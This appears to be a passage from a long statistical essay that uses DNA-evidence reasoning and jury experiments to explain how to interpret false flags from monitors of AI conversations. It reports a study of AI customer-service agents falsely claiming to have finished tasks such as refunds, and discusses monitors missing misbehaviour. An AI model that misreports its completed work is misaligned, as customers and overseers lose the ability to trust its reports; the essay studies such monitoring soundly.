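Real suspects are seldom picked at random, and there is nearly always some other evidence. Bayes' theorem handles it by further multiplication, as the defence tried to show the jury at Denis Adams's first trial. Aitken and Taroni give the figures:

- The jurors were to start from odds of 200,000 to 1 against guilt.
- The defence put the match probability at 1 in 20 million. Multiplying the odds by 20 million makes them 100 to 1 in favour of guilt.
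- The defence gave the victim's mismatched description and failed identification a probability of 0.1 if he was guilty and 0.9 if he was innocent, which divides the odds by 9 and leaves about 11 to 1.
- The defence gave the former girlfriend's alibi a probability of 0.25 if he was guilty and 0.5 if he was innocent, which halves the odds to about 5.6 to 1.

Odds of 5.6 to 1 are a probability of 85%, which few people would call proof beyond reasonable doubt. That figure depends heavily on the match probability.

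| Match probability | Odds on guilt after all the evidence | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 million (prosecution) | 56 to 1 for | 98% |
| 1 in 20 million (defence) | 5.6 to 1 for | 85% |
| 1 in 2 million (defence's alternative) | 1.8 to 1 against | 36% |

It also depends on the figures for the other evidence, which were only illustrations. A juror who thought a guilty man could find an alibi witness as easily as an innocent one would leave out the last step and get 11 to 1, or 92%.

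The same calculation works with counts. Among 200,000 other local men, the expected number of coincident matches is 0.01. The failed identification and the alibi are together 18 times more probable if one of those men was the attacker than if Adams was, so each of those men should count 18 times as heavily as Adams. That raises the 0.01 to 0.18, and 1/(1 + 0.18) is again 85%. The island formula still works when there is other evidence, as long as each person in N is weighted by how plausible a suspect they are.

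### Dismissing a match because others would match

Suppose Adams's barrister had told the jury that three other men in Britain would be expected to match, so the DNA proved nothing. William Thompson and Edward Schumann named this mistake the defence attorney's fallacy in 1987, in the paper that also named the prosecutor's fallacy. For a man chosen at random from 60 million, a match raises the chance that he is the source from 1 in 60 million to 1 in 4. The DNA is extremely strong evidence because it rules out nearly everyone else in the country, even though it isn't enough to convict anyone by itself.

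The barrister would also be wrong to present 1 in 4 as the final answer when there is other evidence, as the judges in *Regina v Doheny, Adams* showed with their example of 26 men. But if the match is the prosecution's only evidence, pointing to the other people who would match is a sound argument.

A manager who ignores all of a monitor's flags because about 1,000 a month will be false commits the same fallacy. The manager could still be nearly right, depending on how many true cases there are, and on this point the comparison with DNA no longer holds.

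### An unknown number of true cases

The "1" in 1/(1 + Np) stands for the murderer. In a month of AI conversations, the corresponding number of true cases is unknown.

The false share of flags is the share of flagged items that are harmless, and so the chance that a flag picked at random is false. To work it out, one also needs the detection rate, the share of true cases that the monitor flags. Write H for the number of harmless conversations, T for the number of true cases, f for the false-flag rate and d for the detection rate. The monitor raises about Hf false flags and Td true ones, so

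false share of flags = Hf / (Hf + Td)

Suppose the monitor in the invented deployment detects 80% of true cases.

| True cases in the month | True flags | False flags | All flags | False share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 | 93% |
| 1,250 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 999 | 8,999 | 11% |

The expected number of false flags hardly changes from row to row, but the share of flags that are false falls from 100% to 11%. If an evaluator reports only "about 1,000 false flags a month", readers can't tell which of the four months it describes.

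A flag is d/f times as probable for a true case as for a harmless conversation, which is 0.8 ÷ 0.0001, or 8,000 times. If fewer than about 1 conversation in 8,000 is a true case, most flags will be false. In a month with 100 true cases among 10 million conversations, a flag raises a conversation's chance of being a true case from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 14. Most flags that month are false, but a manager who ignored them all would lose a great deal of information.

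Guessing the number of true cases from experience elsewhere is risky. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied AI customer-service agents that claim to have finished a task, such as issuing a refund, when the database shows that they haven't. This happened in about 420 of 4,029 simulated retail conversations, or 10%. In simulated telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, it happened in 15 of 4,050, or 0.4%. If a monitor had a detection rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 1% in both settings, about 10% of its flags would be false in retail and 77% in telecom.

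Researchers have begun to estimate rare misbehaviour before a model is released. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it will produce the behaviour if submitted repeatedly. A few queries in any set have much higher probabilities than the rest, and the researchers found that these highest probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries increases. By extending that trend, they could forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

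This tells a developer whether to expect any true cases, but not how many. To get the expected number, the developer has to add up the elicitation probabilities of all the queries in the month. If 1,000 of the 10 million conversations begin with a query that has a 10% chance of producing the behaviour, and the rest have almost no chance, the expected number of true cases is 100. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the related task of precisely measuring the probability of an individual rare event, and warns that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. More precise probabilities would improve the sum, but the developer would still need to know which queries real users will send.

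### A flag as a database hit

The monitor searches everything to find behaviours to flag, as the police searched the DNA database and found Raymond Easton. Lawyers and statisticians have argued for decades about whether a match found this way is weaker evidence than a match with someone the police already suspected. Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, call the first the "trawl case" and the second the "confirmation case".

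They were attacking two reports by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. Its 1992 report recommended using a database match only as grounds for testing the suspect at further loci, and telling the jury only the figures for those loci. The 1996 report let the jury hear about the original match, but recommended multiplying the match probability by the number of people in the database. If a search of 100,000 profiles found one match, with a match probability of 1 in 10 million, the expert would tell the jury "1 in 100".

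Donnelly and Friedman accept that a search of 100,000 innocent people has about a 1 in 100 chance of finding a match. But a court wants to know whether the man who matched is the source, and his chance of matching if he is innocent is still 1 in 10 million. They compare the search to looking for a biased coin in a piggy bank. Someone takes out a handful of coins and tosses each 20 times, and only one comes up heads every time. If anything, the ordinary results of the other coins make that one more suspicious, because they rule out the others. If the database contains everybody who could have committed the crime, a single match is conclusive unless the laboratory has made an error.

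Balding and Donnelly (1996) had already reached the same conclusion in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, but the argument continued. Kaye (2008) wrote in *Rounding Up the Usual Suspects* that the question had divided scientists and that courts were only starting to face it.

Mortera and Dawid show that both sides' figures lead to the same final odds if people use them correctly. The 1-in-100 figure applies to the claim that somebody in the database is the source. Before the search, that claim is about 100,000 times more probable than the claim that this particular man is, which offsets the weaker evidence. Jurors may mistakenly combine "1 in 100" with the tiny prior chance that one man is the source, and so discount the evidence twice for the same search. This risk makes Donnelly and Friedman's position seem right, since the jury is trying one man.

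Their distinction also applies to flags. Suppose a user complains that the AI deceived them, staff run the monitor on that conversation, and it raises a flag. If 1 complaint in 100 is justified, and the monitor's error rates are the same for complaints as for other conversations, the chance that the flag is true is almost 99%. In a month with 100 true cases, a flag from the general search has a 7% chance of being true. The monitor's evidence is equally strong in both cases, and the chances differ only because of the complaint.

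However, the piggy-bank argument doesn't apply to flagged conversations. Ruling out other people makes a DNA suspect more likely to be the source because there is only one source. Finding nine million other conversations harmless doesn't make the flagged one more likely to be harmful, because any number of conversations could be harmful, including none.

An evaluator looking at a whole month of conversations asks something closer to the National Research Council's question, which is whether the source is in the database at all. Donnelly and Friedman point out that a single match can be evidence that it is not. Suppose the match probability is 1 in a million and the database holds 3 million people. We would expect about three coincident matches, plus a fourth match if the source is in the database. If the search finds only one match, the source is probably not in the database, although the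 person who matched is still far more suspect than before. An evaluator can likewise compare the number of flags with the expected number of false flags.

### Comparing the flags with the expected number

If the monitor is expected to raise 1,000 false flags in a month and raises 1,080 flags in all, about 80 of them are probably true. The share of flags that are false is then 1,000 ÷ 1,080, or 93%. This calculation doesn't require knowing the detection rate.

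The detection rate is needed to estimate the number of true cases, including those the monitor missed. If it catches 80% of them, 80 true flags imply 100 true cases. The general formula is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and also serves to correct the results of medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two lines. Let s be the share of all items that the monitor flags and θ (theta) the prevalence, meaning the share that are true cases. Flags come from both true cases and harmless items, so

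s = dθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (s − f) / (d − f)

In the example, s is 0.000108, f is 0.0001 and d is 0.8, so θ is 0.00001, or 100 in 10 million.

AI researchers use the correction mostly for language models that grade other models' answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers but also 30% of incorrect ones. If it accepts 30% of a model's answers, the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is zero rather than the naive 30%, because the grader would accept 30% even if every answer were wrong.

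They also give a formula for the uncertainty of the estimate, which shows why rare misbehaviour is so much harder to count than wrong answers. If n is the number of items examined, and the evaluator measured f on m₀ harmless test items and d on m₁ true cases, the variance of θ is approximately

[ s(1 − s)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² d(1 − d)/m₁ ] / (d − f)²

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. Suppose the evaluator measured the false-flag rate on 20,000 harmless conversations and the detection rate on 100 true cases.

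| Flags in the month | Harmless test conversations | Estimated true cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 | 20,000 | 100 | About 890 |
| 1,080 | 2 million | 100 | About 100 |
| 8,999 | 20,000 | 10,000 | About 1,000 |

The estimate in the top row is too imprecise to use because it is the difference between two very small, nearly equal numbers, one of which the test measured badly. Even with 2 million test conversations, we can't distinguish 100 true cases from none. But when flags greatly outnumber the expected false ones, as in the bottom row, a test of ordinary size is good enough. The comparison is therefore much better for showing that misbehaviour is common than for showing that it is rare.

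The correction also assumes that the error rates measured in the test still apply in use. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a grader's error rates are measured on one model's answers and reused for another's. On biology questions, one grader's value of d − f was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Reusing error rates can lead an evaluator to conclude confidently that the worse model is better. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) openly relies on this kind of transfer. Its classifier checked 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers for similarity. The test of its accuracy included no pairs from two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the error rates were the same for those pairs.

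In that test, the classifier wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a rate of 3.2%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.7% to 9%. If nearly all of the 65,704 pairs were dissimilar, the expected number of false positives could be anywhere from 430 to 5,900.

A low number of flags may also mean that the monitor doesn't work. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a batch of 220 conversations, the AI grader behind the gate wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but its developers had connected the gate only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so no note could make a conversation fail. Zhang and colleagues point out that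 the Rogan-Gladen correction can't recover the number of true cases from zero flags.

In an earlier batch, the gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found, a detection rate of 22% with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%. If the monitor in the invented deployment had the same interval for its detection rate, its 80 true flags could come from a total of about 150 to 1,270 true cases.

### Reading a sample of the flags

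Having people read some of the flagged conversations is a simpler way to estimate the false share. Suppose reviewers take a random sample of 200 from the month's 1,080 flags and judge 185 of them to be false. The estimated false share is 92.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 95%, so probably between 50 and 130 of the 1,080 flags are true. This method doesn't require the false-flag rate, the detection rate or the number of true cases. Because the flags come from real traffic, it also doesn't matter whether the test conversations resembled that traffic.

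The sample also gives a better estimate of the false-flag rate than most tests could. If 92.5% of the 1,080 flags are false, the monitor wrongly flagged 999 of about 10 million harmless conversations, or 1 in 10,000. The interval around 999 runs from about 950 to 1,030. Reviewers need to read only 200 flagged conversations to get this estimate, far fewer than if they checked the month's traffic at random.

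The sample has to be random, because reviewers who start with the monitor's highest-confidence flags will probably overestimate the share that are true. If false flags arrive in groups, the interval should be wider. Reviewers can't learn from a sample of flags about the true cases the monitor missed. In the batch of 100 coffee orders, they would have had no flags to read.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and when most flags are false, these mistakes inflate the number reported as true. Advani compared human labels with automatic ones for 200 failed customer-service conversations and found that they agreed 91.5% of the time. Suppose reviewers misjudge 8.5% of true flags and 8.5% of false ones. In a month with 1,080 flags, of which 80 are true, they would correctly confirm about 73 true flags and wrongly confirm 85 false ones. They would report 158 true flags, almost twice the real number, and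 more than half of those would be harmless conversations.

The Rogan-Gladen correction can fix this if the evaluator knows the reviewers' error rates. It works much better here than on the whole month's conversations, because about 1 flagged conversation in 14 contains the behaviour, compared with 1 in 100,000 overall. One way to learn the error rates is to add conversations with known answers to the reviewers' queue. Donnelly and Friedman worried that once police have a DNA match, they and their witnesses will tend to find evidence that fits it. Reviewers who know that the monitor flagged everything in their queue may do the same. Including some harmless conversations that the monitor didn't flag would counter this bias.

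Zhang and colleagues used a stricter procedure on another batch of coffee orders. One reviewer looked for problems, and then a second, sceptical one tried to refute each finding. Of 147 suspected problems, 85 were confirmed, 22 were explicitly refuted, and 40 were neither. If all 40 were real, 15% of the suspected problems would be false, and if none were, 42% would be. An evaluator who makes reviewers label every problem "true" or "false" hides this range.

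A single false share can also hide large differences between kinds of flag. Suppose 40 of the 1,080 flags are for helping someone build a weapon, and 10 of those are true. The other 1,040 are for minor dishonesty, and 70 of those are true. The false share is 93% overall but 75% for the weapons flags. A random sample of 200 flags would include only about seven weapons flags. Reviewers should read all 40 and sample the rest, then average the two false shares, weighting each by the total number of flags of that kind.

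The monitor's threshold may also need to differ by severity. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested AI models on simulated company records in which three employees posed a security threat. A rule that required two separate warning signs for an alarm could never catch the careless employee, whose only warning sign was posting a password in shared code. Loosening the rule for everyone would catch this employee but raise more false alarms, so Flynt recommends a different threshold for each type of threat.

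### Coincidences and mistakes

When reviewers judge a flag to be false, it helps to record why. A DNA match with an innocent person can be coincident, because he shares the measured profile, or mistaken, because the laboratory reported a profile he doesn't have. *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* (Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 2003) shows how much the numbers of coincident and mistaken matches can differ. In a population of 10 million, about ten people have a profile shared by one person in a million. If the laboratory also reports a false match for 0.3% of people without the profile, a rate based on old proficiency tests, there would be another 30,000 apparent matches. With no other evidence, someone who appears to match has only a 10 in 30,010 chance of having the profile, and an even smaller chance of being the source.

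The calculation applies even to one suspect picked at random, because before the test he is 3,000 times more likely to be the victim of a laboratory error than to have the profile. The 30,000 mistaken matches are hypothetical, since nobody tests 10 million people for one crime. Donnelly and Friedman add that the relevant error rate covers only errors that would produce a false match in this case, not every error the laboratory makes. In their lottery comparison, the announcer may misread the winning number more often than any given ticket wins, but people rightly believe the announcement because a misreading would have had to produce that exact number. Similarly, most laboratory errors would make two samples differ rather than match. Contamination is an exception, as in Adam Scott's case, because it puts one person's DNA into another sample and can create a false match. Donnelly and Friedman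 think such errors are less likely after a database search, since laboratories usually profile the crime sample and the suspect at different times and often in different places.

Unlike a laboratory, a monitor examines all 10 million. Some of its false flags are coincidences. For example, a novelist might ask for a scene in which a character plans a poisoning, and the conversation would contain what the monitor is meant to detect. Other false flags are mistakes, such as when the software attaches a flag to the wrong conversation.

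These two kinds of error need different checks. Retesting Easton's DNA at more loci exposed a coincidence, but a fresh sample is the better protection against contamination. Rerunning the monitor on the correct record will remove a misplaced flag, but the monitor will probably flag the novelist again. To clear the novelist, someone has to use information the monitor ignored, such as the book's earlier chapters. If 900 of the month's 1,000 false flags are coincidences and 100 are misplaced, fixing the software would remove only the misplaced ones, lowering the share of flags that are false from 93% to 92%.

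## What experiments show about how people read rates and counts

Since the 1980s, psychologists and lawyers have tested how people read match probabilities. Usually, mock jurors read or watch an invented trial and judge it, and different groups get the same evidence in different words. In general, people find a match less impressive when they hear how many others would match. Whether a count therefore communicates better than a rate depends on what "better" means.

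Reading rates and counts well can mean calculating correctly. In a month with 100 true cases, someone who knows the monitor's error rates should be able to work out that 93% of the flags are false. It can also mean giving the evidence its due weight. A flag in that month should raise the chance that a conversation is a true case from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 14, so a reader who jumps to 99% has misjudged it, as has one who doesn't react at all. Or it can mean making good decisions, which readers can fail to do even when they calculate correctly. An example of a good decision is not suspending a user over a single unchecked flag.

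Researchers also use "frequency" loosely, for three different things. "1 in 1,000 people" is a rate expressed in people, while "20,000 people in this city" is an expected count. Natural frequencies are counts of cases from one population, including both true cases and errors, such as 80 true flags among 1,080. A finding about one of these may not hold for the others.

### A 2% chance or 20,000 people

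Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, compared how people respond to a probability and to an expected count. In the study, 144 students read about a man in a ski mask who robbed a liquor store. Police stopped a suspect nearby who matched the clerk's description of the robber's height, weight and clothing, and they found the mask and the money in a bin near him. The students estimated the chance that he was guilty, then estimated it again after learning that a hair from the mask was indistinguishable from his.

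Half the students read that there was only a 2% chance of a hair match if the suspect was innocent. The others read that 2% of people have hair like his, which would be about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

| | Read "a 2% chance" | Read "2% of people, or 20,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 72 | 72 |
| Average estimate of guilt before the hair evidence | 27% | 22% |
| Average estimate afterwards | 72% | 53% |
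| Answered exactly 98% (prosecutor's fallacy) | 16 | 3 |
| Did not change their estimate (defence attorney's fallacy) | 6 | 12 |

The students were told to ignore reasonable doubt and say how likely it was that the man did it, so the experiment measured how much weight they gave the evidence rather than what they would have decided. Giving them the count greatly reduced the number who subtracted 2% from 100%. It may also have led more students to ignore the hair altogether, although the difference between 6 and 12 could be due to chance.

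On average, however, the students who read the count were further from the right answer. When Thompson and Schumann applied Bayes' theorem to each student's starting estimate, the correct final estimates averaged 93%. With a 2% match probability, a match is 50 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if the suspect is innocent. The averages in the table imply that students who read the probability treated a match as about 7 times as likely, and students who read the count treated it as about 4 times as likely.

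The 93% benchmark is too high if an innocent man's hair could match for reasons other than coincidence. Suppose a student thought there was also a 10% chance that the examiner would wrongly declare a match. The total chance of a false match would then be about 12%, and a student who began at 25% should have finished at 74%, close to what the first group said. But both groups read about the same examiner, so such doubts don't explain why students gave lower estimates when they read the count than when they read the probability.

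In a second experiment, 73 students read about a detective who thought a murder suspect had a 10% chance of being guilty. The detective then learned that the suspect shared the killer's blood type, which 1 person in 100 has. The students read two bad arguments about this match. In one, the prosecution put the chance of guilt at 99%. In the other, the defence said that 2,000 people in the city would have the same blood type, so the match had little relevance.

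Fifty students thought the defence's argument was correct, 21 thought the prosecution's was, and only 16 rejected both. On average, they thought the detective should raise the estimate to 28%, but the correct figure was 92%. About two-thirds said at least once that the match should make no difference.

Of the 37 students who had so far seen only the prosecution's argument, 18 also said that the detective shouldn't change the estimate, so the figure of 2,000 people can't be the only reason for that answer. Thompson and Schumann suggest that these students sensed something "fishy" in the argument and rejected the evidence along with it. If so, an evaluator who exaggerates what a low false-flag rate proves could lead careful readers to disregard the monitor.

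### Counts that do part of the sum

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues think that people reason badly about probabilities largely because of how they receive them. A percentage such as "the monitor flags 80% of true cases" leaves out how many true cases there are, and the reader has to put that information back. Natural frequencies keep it in. Here is the same month described in both ways:

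- Probabilities: 0.001% of conversations are true cases. The monitor flags 80% of true cases and 0.01% of harmless conversations.
- Natural frequencies: of 10 million conversations, 100 are true cases, and the monitor flags 80 of these. It also flags about 1,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones.

To find what share of flags are true, a reader given probabilities has to multiply 0.00001 by 0.8, multiply 0.99999 by 0.0001, and divide the first product by their sum. With natural frequencies, the share is 80 out of 1,080.

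Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea on 127 advanced law students and 27 professional jurists in Germany, who each read two realistic rape case files. In one case, the victim had tentatively identified the defendant before his DNA matched. In the other, police had found the defendant through a DNA database and had little other evidence. Each person read one file with the expert's figures as probabilities and the other with the figures as natural frequencies, in varying order.

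In the natural-frequency version, about 10 of the 10 million men who fitted the attacker's description would have the DNA profile. The laboratory would also wrongly report a match for about 100 of the others. That makes 110 reported matches, so a man with a reported match has a 10 in 110 chance of having the profile and, without other evidence, a 1 in 110 chance of being the source.

Only one student and a few of the jurists calculated the right answers from probabilities, while 40% to 50% of the students and 70% to 75% of the jurists did so from natural frequencies. Lack of effort does not explain the errors, since the typical participant spent more than an hour and a half on the task, and students who could earn a bonus for correct answers did no better. More than half of the answers to the probability version came from subtracting one of the expert's figures from 100%, and most of the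 rest repeated a figure from the testimony. Even people who had just solved the problem with natural frequencies could not solve it with probabilities.

In the same experiment, guilty verdicts were 50% to 100% more common when the DNA evidence was presented as probabilities than as natural frequencies. The victim's identification made less difference than this. In the database case, the DNA was almost the only evidence and left about a 1% chance that the defendant was the source, so fewer convictions clearly meant better decisions. But about a third of the students and about a third of the jurists still convicted after reading natural frequencies. In the case with an eyewitness, nobody can say which verdict was right.

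David Kaye, who edited the journal in which Lindsey and colleagues published the experiment, objected in his preface that the people who read natural frequencies had been given the numbers of true and false matches and only had to divide one number by another, while the others had to work out a method for themselves. He thought it remained unknown whether rewriting percentages as frequencies would help on its own. He also noted that the "correct" answers assume that all the men were equally likely to be the source beforehand, which is hard to defend when the victim has picked one of them out.

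Kaye's first point describes the experiment fairly, but supporters of natural frequencies could reply that the format is meant to spare readers the work. The point matters more for AI monitoring, where the evaluator often can't supply both numbers. "About 1,000 false flags a month" gives readers the expected number of errors but not the number of true flags, so they have only one of the two numbers the German lawyers had.

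*Communicating statistical information*, a shorter report of the same research, had already appeared in *Science* in 2000. It is often cited for the claim that natural frequencies help in both medicine and law, but its legal results don't independently confirm the German experiment.

Other studies have found much lower success rates. In 2017, McDowell and Jacobs combined the results of many experiments on problems of this kind and found that 24% of people solved them when given natural frequencies, compared with 4% when given probabilities. Weber, Binder and Krauss investigated why so many still fail in a paper in the collection *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019), and found that many people converted the natural frequencies back into probabilities and then got stuck. The jurists' 70% to 75% is therefore unusually high, and it comes from only 27 people.

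Many people get even a single multiplication wrong. In one of Koehler's experiments, described by Lindsey and colleagues, mock jurors were told that the match probability was 1 in 1,000 and asked how many other people would match in a city of 500,000. The correct answer, 500, was given by 60.7% of those who saw the figure as a frequency and 42.1% of those who saw it as a probability. Lindsey and colleagues had better results with 20 university students, 19 of whom correctly multiplied a frequency of one in a million by a database of 500,000 people. Still, an evaluator who publishes only a rate and a volume of traffic should assume that many readers won't work out the expected number of errors.

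### Bringing other people to mind

Koehler had another explanation, unrelated to arithmetic, for why counts weaken DNA evidence. Newswise's *Conviction or Acquittal* (1998), a press release about his research, reports his finding that jurors will think DNA evidence either irrefutable or unpersuasive, depending on how an attorney describes it. The release describes him as a consultant for O. J. Simpson's defence.

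In experiments published in 2001, some mock jurors read that the suspect would have a 0.1% probability of matching a blood specimen if he weren't the source. Others read that one in a thousand people in Houston who weren't the source would also match. Lindsey and colleagues report that most people who read the probability wording were 99% certain that the suspect was the source, while more than a third of those who read the frequency wording were equally certain that he was not. An article in Times Higher Education reports that 56% of those who read the probability wording thought he was 99% likely to be the source, compared with 10% of those who read the frequency wording. The article gives inconsistent match figures, so the exact size of the gap is doubtful.

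These wordings differ in both the form of the number and the people it refers to, since one gives a probability about a suspect and the other gives a frequency among other people. Koehler therefore also tested the two mixtures, a frequency about the suspect and a percentage of the people in Houston. Both had effects between those of the original wordings, so both differences seem to matter.

The experiment measured belief and verdicts, so it can't show which group was nearer the truth. Given a match probability of 1 in 1,000, someone who began with a 10% suspicion should end up at 99%, while someone who began by thinking the suspect no more likely than any of 100,000 other people should end up at only about 1%. Either answer could be reasonable for some juror, but changing the wording shouldn't move similar jurors from one to the other.

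Koehler and the psychologist Laura Macchi developed this explanation into a theory, exemplar cueing, in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (2004). An exemplar is an example of the event that comes to mind. In their theory, jurors take the possibility of coincidence more seriously if they can easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. For this to happen, the wording must direct attention to many people, and the population must be large enough for the expected count of matches to exceed one.

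Koehler and Macchi (2009), in *Comments on "Getting Scarred and Winning Lotteries"*, set out the predictions for their murder case. The match probability was 1 in 100,000, and the killer lived in either a town of 500 people or a city of 5 million, so the expected number of coincident matches was 0.005 in the town and 50 in the city.

| What jurors read | Town of 500 | City of 5 million |
|---|---|---|
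| A 0.001% chance that the suspect would match | Convincing | Convincing |
| A 1 in 100,000 chance that the suspect would match | Convincing | Convincing |
| 0.001% of people would match | Convincing | Less convincing |
| 1 in 100,000 people would match | Convincing | Less convincing |

They say that their results fitted these predictions. Using "1 in 100,000" instead of "0.001%" had a weaker effect, which chance alone would produce about 8% of the time. They also found that jurors were more impressed by a match when the figure mentioned a fraction of a person. According to a summary in Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007), *Statistics in the Jury Box*, the versions included "0.1 out of 10,000", "1 out of 100,000" and "2 out of 200,000", which are all the same rate. Jurors who saw the first version may have worried less about coincidence because a tenth of a person is hard to picture.

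Newell, Mitchell and Hayes (2007), in *Getting scarred and winning lotteries*, tried to test the theory outside the courtroom and found only limited support for it. In three experiments, they asked people whether they would do things such as buy a lottery ticket or take part in a clinical trial. One group read that a lottery sold 50 tickets a day and that they had a 1% chance of buying a winner. Another group read the same about a lottery that sold 5,000. The expected number of winning tickets is 0.5 in the small lottery and 50 in the large one, so on the researchers' reading of the theory, the large lottery should be more attractive. They found that people's answers depended instead on whether the chance appeared as a frequency, such as 20 out of 2,000.

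Koehler and Macchi replied that this did not test their theory, because the lottery question directed people's attention to their own ticket, and the theory says that exemplars come to mind only when attention is on many cases. They added that a 1% chance was probably too high, since people don't find such events hard to imagine. Newell and colleagues answered in *Missing the target* that their experiments did test the theory's central claim, and that somebody needed to clarify what counts as a "target".

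Koehler and Macchi describe their earlier prediction correctly, as their conditions for the 5-million city show. But the reply makes their theory harder to refute, because critics can't always tell in advance whether a sentence is about one case or many. That leaves little evidence for the more specific claim that the expected count has to exceed one. Both sides accept the broader idea that people give more weight to rare events they can imagine.

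The two accounts make different predictions for a small AI deployment, such as the agent whose 500 tasks a month produce an expected 0.05 false flags. If stating a rate as a frequency is enough to make readers imagine errors, "1 in 10,000 tasks" should make them doubt a flag. Exemplar cueing predicts that it won't, because 500 tasks are too few for a false flag to be expected. Both accounts predict doubt for a deployment with 1,000 false flags a month.

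Cowley (2017), in *'The Innocent v The Fickle Few'*, tested a subtler cue on 64 members of the public, using a burglary case. Some read that the suspect would have a 0.0001% chance of matching if he weren't the source, and others read that he would "nonetheless" match with that probability. Cowley meant the word to make people think of other suspects. People who read it gave lower ratings of guilt on average, but the word seemed to change their verdicts only when they also learned that somebody had used the suspect's debit card across town at the time of the crime. Among people who learned this, 50% of those who read the plain sentence found him guilty, compared with 19% of those who read "nonetheless".

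Each group had only 16 people, so the comparison is between eight guilty verdicts and three. Both sentences were also about the suspect, so neither should have brought other people to mind under Koehler and Macchi's rule. The result is too weak to support or undermine their theory.

### What the count is a count of

Outside the courtroom, a frequency can worry people more than the equivalent probability. In 2000, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor studied how people judge the danger of releasing psychiatric patients. As Cowley describes the study, people thought a patient posed a greater risk when they read a figure such as "1 in 20" than when they read 0.05. The frequency brought frightening images of patients to mind.

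In the DNA experiments, a frequency made people less inclined to convict, but the psychology could be the same as in the psychiatric study. A frequency seems to make people give more weight to whatever it counts. People in Koehler's experiments found the match less convincing because they imagined innocent men who matched, and the danger seemed real to people in the psychiatric study because they imagined violent patients.

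If that also holds for AI monitoring, "1,000 false flags a month" would make readers distrust the monitor, while "100 deceptive conversations a month" would make them worry about the AI. A company could then make the same month's results look harmless or alarming by choosing which count to report as a number and which as a percentage. None of the experiments above tested this with flags, but their results suggest it.

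Denominator neglect also affects how people read counts. They pay attention to the number of events and too little to the number of opportunities for them. In a well-known type of experiment, people win a prize if they draw a winning jelly bean from a bowl. Cowley notes that they tend to prefer a bowl with 10 winners among 100 beans to one with 1 winner among 10, although the chances are identical. People also often choose a large lottery over a small one with better odds.

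An expected count alone makes this mistake easy because it has no denominator. The invented monitor produces 1,000 false flags a month or 12,000 a year, and someone who doesn't notice the period may think the second figure describes a worse monitor. If traffic doubles, so does the number of false flags, even though each user is no more likely to be flagged by mistake. Readers of a rate have the opposite problem, since 1 in 10,000 sounds negligible whether the monitor examines 500 tasks or 10 million conversations.

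### How much weight is enough

Most research on jurors finds that they give match evidence too little weight. Four of the earlier DNA studies that Kaye and colleagues summarise report this undervaluation. One of the four, *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence* (Nance and Morris, 2005), used a match probability of 1 in 40,000. If people generally undervalue matches, wording that makes a match less persuasive will usually make the problem worse, even if it prevents some people from committing the prosecutor's fallacy.

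Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, questioned whether jurors are really so cautious. They recruited 541 American adults online to read about a sexual assault in which the evidence against the suspect was either DNA or a shoeprint. The expert described a match of moderate or very great strength in one of three ways:

| | Moderate | Very strong |
|---|---|---|
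| Match probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| Likelihood ratio: how many times more likely the findings are if the suspect is the source | 100 | 1 million |
| Words | "Moderate support" | "Very strong support" |

People who received the match probability read it first as one in a hundred people and then as one chance in a hundred, so the experiment didn't test a rate against a count. It does show how much weight readers give such figures, and whether they do better with numbers or words.

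Before hearing about the match, 3.6% of participants would have convicted. Afterwards, 24.1% of those given DNA evidence and 9.9% of those given shoeprint evidence would have. The strength of the match affected the conviction rate only when the expert gave a match probability. "Very strong support" produced no more convictions than "moderate support", which suggests that verbal labels are a poor substitute for match probabilities.

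Many participants rated the chance of guilt on a 17-point scale where each step changed the odds about tenfold. On average, the very strong evidence moved them about two steps and the moderate evidence about one, so evidence that was 10,000 times stronger had only about ten times the effect on the odds. They treated odds of a million as if they were about 100, and odds of 100 as if they were about 10.

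That may be partly sensible, though it looks like a serious failure to understand large numbers. Participants also estimated the chances of a laboratory error and of somebody planting the evidence, and when these are much more likely than coincidence, a smaller match probability adds little to the strength of the evidence. Thompson and Newman put each person's estimates into Bayes' theorem and found that people had given the DNA about the right weight but the shoeprint about 30 times too little.

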